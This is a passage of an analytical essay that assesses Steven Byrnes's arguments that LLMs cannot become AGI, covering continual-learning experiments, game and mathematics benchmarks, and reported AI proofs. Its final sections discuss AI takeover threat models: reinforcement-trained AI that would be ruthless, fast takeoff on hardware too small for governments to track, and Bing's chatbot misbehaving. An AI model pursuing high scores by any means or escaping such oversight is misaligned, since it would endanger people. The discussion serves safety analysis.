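Suppose there are two possible answers, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.25 while the teacher gives it 0.75. The distance is 0.25 × log(1/3) + 0.75 × log 3, or about 0.55, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. In practice, the researchers got better results with P and Q swapped.

Researchers tested self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Training on the articles as plain text produced fully correct answers 9% of the time, compared with 80% for training on question-and-answer pairs and 89% for self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the figures were 7%, 80% and 98%, in the same order. Self-distillation also taught one model three skills in turn (chemistry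 questions, using software tools and medical reasoning), and the model kept the earlier skills as it learned new ones, although the researchers say some loss of older abilities remains.

Self-distillation also worked better in larger models. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary training in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. Larger models make better use of their prompts, so this fits the commenter's 2020 suggestion that quick adaptation helps permanent learning.

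Researchers disagree about how well this lasts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) described a closely related method called SDPO and reported that it largely avoids forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used SDPO to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Its accuracy on AIME contest problems rose from 33% to 56% after the mathematics stage but fell back to 34% by the end. Its accuracy on tool use fell from 49% before training to 10% at the end. GRPO, a more established form of reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers, gained less from the mathematics stage (45%) but finished above the starting point in every category. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to SDPO correcting every token, so that the model repeatedly copies quirks in the teacher's wording. The experiment also had only four stages,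 far fewer than the 500 insights in Byrnes's example.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Byrnes doubted that temporary adaptation could carry a model more than "a couple steps" beyond familiar concepts. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, is a harder test of that than anything available in 2020. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

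*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the other, the program also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses it when it gets long. The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the other. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none".

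The weights were the same throughout, so the whole difference in scores came from temporary memory. This is good evidence that temporary memory can take a model further than Byrnes expected. The lower score supports a different worry of his, that a model wastes effort recovering ideas it has already had, since rebuilding its understanding from short notes evidently hurt Astra's performance a lot. Neither set-up makes the learning permanent, because once the program clears the record of a game, the weights contain nothing about it.

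Astra also learned from little experience. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. In its notes it invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. It is hard to say whether any of this lies more than a couple of steps from the training data, because Byrnes never defined a step. ARC Prize builds the games from very basic notions, so the new rules combine simple pieces. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

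### New ideas in mathematics

Proofs of famous open problems are a better test of invention, because no training data contained the answers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a family of functions closely tied to the prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

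Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture. It says that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix in a number of steps polynomial in n. The determinant, which looks very similar, has such circuits. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as roughly

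exp( c (log n)^(4/3) )

for some constant c > 0. A polynomial nᵏ is exp(k log n), and however large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n by any constant factor. The permanent therefore needs more than polynomially many steps. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Neither the bounds nor a Lean check can show whether these proofs contain new concepts. Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before it, so it accepts a valid proof whether it uses a new idea or a large combination of old ones.

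Experts' surprise is a better guide, though an indirect one. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. The school method gives ω = 3, and Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Many researchers believed the true value was 2, but on 24 November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If familiar techniques were enough, experts had overlooked the right combination of them for over fifty years.

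The most direct judgement concerns the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does, assuming P ≠ NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area typically use a code, which writes out a solution redundantly so that a checker can catch errors by reading a few places. Moshkovitz found that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively, which was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" of earlier work. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, and still thought that there might be a proof using a more natural code.

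That is one expert's reaction on the first evening, when humans had understood almost none of the new proofs, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a system can't invent concepts. The code could still be a new concept even if it only combines known pieces, since Byrnes's own physics student learns quantum capacitance by combining known pieces. On his account, a combination becomes a concept when the thinker can treat it as a unit and build on it, and the proof does build on its code.

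It is less clear what this shows about transformers. Byrnes was asking about a larger GPT-3, trained only to predict text. Today's systems add reinforcement learning, software tools and proof checkers, which can reject a huge number of bad ideas before a person sees them. Their designs are also mostly unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much each part contributed. Crediting a result to a named model can also be misleading. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra, and Astra formalised and checked it. A finished proof also doesn't show that the model retained its new concept. For that, OpenAI would presumably have to train a model on the code, which would raise the same problems as the fine-tuning experiments.

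### Strange failures

Byrnes's imitation objection predicts bizarre behaviour in unfamiliar cases, and some of the fine-tuned models showed it. Lampinen and colleagues trained Gemini on sentences in which the names of fictional celebrities came before their descriptions, then asked it to pick the name that matched a description. Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%, but Gemini scored close to zero. It consistently chose names that had come after descriptions elsewhere in its training. When asked for a head of state, Shi's models sometimes gave the name of the country.

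Both failures have a narrower explanation than Byrnes's. Gemini got nearly all the celebrity questions right when its prompt included the same sentences, and Shi restored much of the missing reasoning by changing one internal state. These models could make the inference, but training had stored the facts in a form they couldn't use for it.

Uneven scores across subjects are even weaker evidence. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, so the gap itself means little. But if the imitation failed mainly on unfamiliar material, we would expect it to do worse at advanced mathematics before everyday computer use. A more likely cause of the gap is that mathematical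 answers are easy to check, which suits them to the kind of reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1.

The contrast is sharper between two of ARC Prize's own tests, ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 had 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.78% on the games, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That looks like the collapse in unfamiliar cases that Byrnes expected. By September, GPT-6 had 95.0% and 99.95%, and by November Google and Anthropic also had models above 97% on the games. *Results* doesn't list the set-up used for each score, so preserved reasoning may account for part of the jump. The rest could mean that the newer models handle novelty better, or that their training now covers games of this kind. If it's the training, the imitation might still break down on tasks further from that training.

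## Byrnes's later writings and the replies to them

In 2023 Byrnes added a note to *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* asking readers not to assume that he still agreed with "all or even most" of it. He didn't say which parts he had dropped. His conclusion got firmer, though. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from June 2025, he wrote that large language models (LLMs) would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever".

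The claim had also become broader. In 2020 Byrnes was talking only about a bigger GPT-3, and he left room for additions to it. By 2025 he was using "LLM" for the whole family, including models with reinforcement learning, images, software tools and other code around them, and he expected none of these additions to be enough for AGI. His test for AGI was whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

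### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's case for a different paradigm starts from the human cortex. He describes it as a learning algorithm that is roughly the same everywhere and starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of six or so layers each. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet this one design let people invent farming, science and computers, which have little to do with life on the savannah. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to discover, and that AI companies are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

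Byrnes thinks the core of intelligence works very differently from training on human text. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, but he says an LLM trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar. Imitating people gives a model powerful abilities quickly, but he thinks this approach is naturally limited to what people already know.

The brain is evidence that some algorithm can do these things, but not that LLMs can't, and Byrnes said he wouldn't argue for that half of his view in the essay. He did answer the objection that someone would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. He wrote that good ideas sometimes wait a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The AI-assisted proof came seventeen months later. His point about slow discoveries still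 holds, but the example now fits poorly with his opinion of LLMs.

In the 2025 instalment of *My AGI safety research*, published in December, Byrnes put the claim more softly, saying he was "guessing" that LLM-like training would plateau before AGI. He admitted that the plateau had not arrived, adding "But any day now, right?", and referred readers to his 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*.

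### The continual-learning argument

Byrnes gave a proper argument in March 2026, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He uses "continual learning" to mean what AlphaZero does over a million practice games, or what a person does over twenty years in a career. The learner keeps changing its weights (or their equivalent in the brain), each new piece of knowledge builds on earlier ones, and the learner can work out things nobody has shown it. Imitation learning means training a model to predict what someone else will do next, which is how LLMs learn from text.

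His example is a deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learns to play Atari games. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how many points it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it compares the estimate with what happened:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts later points. Suppose the network's value for a move was 2, the move earned 1 point, the best next action has a value of 3, and γ is 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7, so the program adjusts the weights to raise the value of that move. The network starts with random play and reaches expert level through a very large number of these adjustments.

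The argument then goes like this:

1. Train a transformer to predict the network's moves as it improves over a million steps. Then freeze the transformer and let it continue alone.
2. To keep up the imitation, the transformer has to make the moves that the network would make after still more learning.
3. Those moves depend on how the network's weights would have changed. The transformer's own weights can't change, so it has to work this out in its activations.
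4. In practice, the only way to find out what millions of steps of learning lead to is to carry them out.
5. Anyone who carries them out, with code that really changes the weights, is running the learning algorithm and no longer imitating it.

Byrnes accepts that a perfect imitator would not have this problem. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and can't be run on any real computer, would eventually find the deep Q network itself. Ordinary training chooses only among the computations a transformer can do with fixed weights. He thinks an LLM can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of introductory category theory, but can't imitate how Joe changes during the month, or at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new field.

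The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Byrnes asserts without proof. He acknowledges that it is false for short stretches of learning, citing von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on how in-context learning can reproduce a few weight updates. He thought future LLMs might match what a sealed data centre full of human geniuses could do in a minute, but not in a hundred years. It isn't clear where between a minute and a hundred years the shortcuts stop working. Laskin and colleagues (2022) reported training a transformer to imitate a reinforcement learner's improvement, a result that Byrnes hesitates to take at face value. A commenter who had started to examine that kind of model also doubted that it learned in this way on such simple tasks, but saw no reason to be sure that a bigger model couldn't, and thought the question could be tested, though the test would be expensive.

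### Linear algebra from a prompt

In the comments, Byrnes proposed an experiment that he said nobody had done. Researchers would train an LLM on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and nothing that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. They would test whether the model could answer tricky questions that go beyond the books and develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicted that it couldn't.

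A commenter called Alex replied that the model could write notes to itself. Once it had written a good explanation of what a matrix is, its early layers could form a rich representation of the idea, which later tokens could look up. The stored keys and values would then do much the same job as updated weights.

Byrnes answered that later layers can pass an insight back to earlier ones only as written text. If the model's weights encode nothing about linear algebra, both the textbook and the notes are "gobbledygook", and the model has a single pass to make sense of them. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If, for illustration, a model needed four layers to grasp each concept after the previous one, a model with 96 layers could follow a chain of 24 concepts. More notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to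 make sense of them in the same way as the textbook. A student's brain changes as she reads, so after a few weeks the same page makes sense to her.

Alex agreed that this would rule out learning the subject from a prompt if no possible text could explain it within one pass, but thought such a text might exist for a near-future model. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another when one doesn't work. This seems to me the crux, because Byrnes's argument requires that better explanations not shorten the chain much. Alex also doubted that an AI would need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, where there are plenty of easy gains within existing concepts.

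Another commenter agreed with Byrnes but asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's output for the previous token, much as it does in Hao and colleagues' version of GPT-2.

As evidence, Byrnes pointed out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that people doing very original work report LLMs falling back on familiar concepts. Both observations fit his view, but also the milder view that models do learn from prompts, but badly when the material is large and unfamiliar. On a small scale, experiments even suggest the opposite of his view. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini often reasoned better about new facts in its prompt than about facts it had trained on, so Byrnes's claim depends on the size of the subject.

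It is also hard to say what Byrnes would count as learning. One commenter worried that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out LLMs doing programming tasks that take an expert eight hours, since the expert has to learn an unfamiliar code base. Byrnes replied that the models aren't learning anything when they do these tasks. He said that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he put at a hundred years of reading around the clock, could do them by recombining what they already knew. He may well be right, but this reasoning lets him put almost any success down to recombination after the fact.

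### How much reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes's March argument is about imitation, but current models also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. He addressed this in July 2026 in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He argued that imitation contributes far more, comparing its contribution to Mount Everest and that of reinforcement learning to an elephant.

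One of his measures is how far each kind of training raises the probability p of solving a problem, counted in bits:

bits = log₂(p after / p before)

In his made-up example, imitation raises the probability from about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, for a random network, to 1 in 1,000, a gain of 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, which adds only about 10 bits but turns a useless system into a useful one.

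A commenter objected that some bits matter far more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up bits but doesn't help with reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning might change a few general habits that affect everything the model does. Byrnes largely agreed, and had never denied that reinforcement learning was important in practice.

Byrnes was less willing to accept that reinforcement learning creates abilities from nothing. Liu and colleagues (2025) had reported that a model solved some problems after reinforcement learning that it had never solved before, however many times it tried. Byrnes suggested that such a problem might need 20 correct steps in a row. If the original model gets each step right 10% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 10²⁰. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes 36%, even though the solution contains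 no new kind of step. So the original model's failures don't prove that the later ability is new. One could also describe many human discoveries this way, as the result of getting familiar steps right more often.

In an exchange about AI mathematics, a commenter argued that mathematical discoveries usually consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that this is true only of small discoveries. He said that number theory grew over 200 years into something its founders couldn't have read, and that AlphaZero surpassed what humans had learned about Go over centuries in a 72-hour training run, but that nothing comparable happens when LLMs go through reinforcement learning. He added that mathematicians could quickly understand the recent AI results using concepts they already had or could get from textbooks. He was mainly thinking of the unit distance conjecture, and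 he wrote this before the proofs of October and November. Dana Moshkovitz's trouble reading the Unique Games proof doesn't fit his description well.

Byrnes still held that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that LLMs can't and never will. He said he was stating this opinion without defending it, and that he found it tricky to turn into concrete predictions.

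### What became of the 2020 objections

Byrnes still makes the sample-efficiency objection, but he has broadened it. His test in 2020 was learning a single concept, quantum capacitance, from one good explanation, while in 2026 it was a whole field of mathematics. He now puts less emphasis on how much data a model needs and more on whether it can keep building on what it knows.

Byrnes grants that an LLM can in principle carry out any computation by writing things down, though he calls this trivial, because the model could follow the steps of a program without understanding it. He now uses the fixed-depth objection as a supporting premise, arguing from the number of layers that a model can't come to understand a deep new subject from its prompt.

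In 2020, Byrnes's imitation objection concerned GPT-3's imitation of inference in the brain. In his later essays, the objection is that the model imitates what people write but fails to copy how they learn. The later argument doesn't depend on the one-layer-per-step idea or the theory of generative models behind it.

The emphasis moved only partly from the architecture to the way a system learns. The distinction between weights and activations was already central in 2020, and layers still matter in the dispute over linear algebra. The clearest sign of the change is that Byrnes now locates the missing ingredient in the code that updates the weights. The March argument does not rule out using that code to update a transformer.

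Byrnes's view of the brain has hardly changed. He says his main worry has been the same since 2019, before GPT-3 existed. On 4 December 2026, Byrnes (2026) repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the cortex's learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs", in a passage he had copied from the previous year with minor updates.

### Adding learning to an LLM

If LLMs are missing code that keeps changing their weights, developers may simply add it. Seth Herd, a coworker of Byrnes, thinks something like this is the most likely route to AI capable of taking control from people. In *My research agenda and work*, Herd expects developers to give LLMs systems for continuous learning and for executive function (managing their own goals and attention). Herd allows that the limitations of LLMs could let Byrnes's kind of AI overtake this one. Another reader had long argued, like Byrnes,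 that learning from the prompt would not be enough. But this view had made their forecasts worse, and they now leaned towards betting that occasional fine-tuning would be enough.

Byrnes's March argument leaves this route out of scope. He wrote that such a system "might or might not exist", which is much more cautious than the "not ever" of 2025. When a commenter brought up Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to an LLM's weights, Byrnes called the idea cool but said it wasn't "real" continual learning. By his standard, a system must be able to build one thing on another all the way from random weights to expertise. The self-distillation experiments, with their three or four stages of training, also fall far short of that.

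### Why the doubt comes with more worry

Byrnes is more worried than most of the field, even though he doubts that LLMs will become AGI, a view that often reassures those who hold it. He describes anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less as wildly over-optimistic.

This is partly because he traces both the limits of LLMs and their fairly good behaviour to their imitation of people, which mostly keeps them within the range of what people do. That range includes some bad behaviour, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023, but Byrnes found its craziness very human. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever gets a high score, by any available means. He expects a system that gets its abilities mainly this way, as brain-like AGI would, to be ruthless unless someone invents a technique to prevent it. He also thinks that more reinforcement learning will gradually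 dilute the niceness of LLMs. He leans towards thinking that LLMs could not wipe out humanity, but he isn't confident.

The other part is speed. In *Foom & Doom 1* Byrnes guessed that training a human-level AI of the new kind would take a thousand times less computation than training an LLM took in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so this would be about 2 × 10²², and he thought a single gaming graphics card could handle it. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one, and governments couldn't track them by monitoring large data centres. He also guessed that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. The new systems might not go on sale before then, so nobody would have much experience with weaker versions.

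The first long comment under *Foom & Doom 1* disputes this part of the argument, I think successfully. The commenter expects a weaker and less efficient version of the new paradigm to come first. Someone with a large data centre should be able to train a system that automates much of AI research well before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make progress smoother by combining the early version with LLMs or training it partly by imitation. A simple core also doesn't imply quick development. The commenter thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but developing them still took many years of work.

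The commenter also argued against Byrnes using AlphaZero, Byrnes's favourite comparison. A skilled human player is about 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman one is about 7.5 above it. From the Go results, the commenter estimated that closing this gap takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, the commenter expected a tenfold increase in computation to add only 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

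Byrnes had anticipated some of this in the essay. He argued that for progress to be slow, something would have to hold it back while still allowing impressive early systems, and he couldn't think of anything that would. He added that once researchers understood the brain's method in outline, they could look up the details in 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. The commenter suggested that the bottleneck could be efficiency, because early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and closing that gap would take a while. That is plausible, and Byrnes's point about neuroscience papers helps his case only if the papers contain the right details.

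Even if the commenter is right about the speed, the new paradigm could still arrive soon. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that needing a new paradigm would not mean AGI is far away, and Byrnes's estimate is compatible with that. In 2025 he put superintelligence "probably" 5 to 25 years away, noting that it took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4. He would want people to start preparing now even if superintelligence were 25 years away.

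This also makes him uneasy about campaigns to pause AI, which focus on LLMs. He thinks the dangerous work is being done by researchers who use small experimental models, publish their results openly, and can tell the campaigners that they don't like LLMs either.
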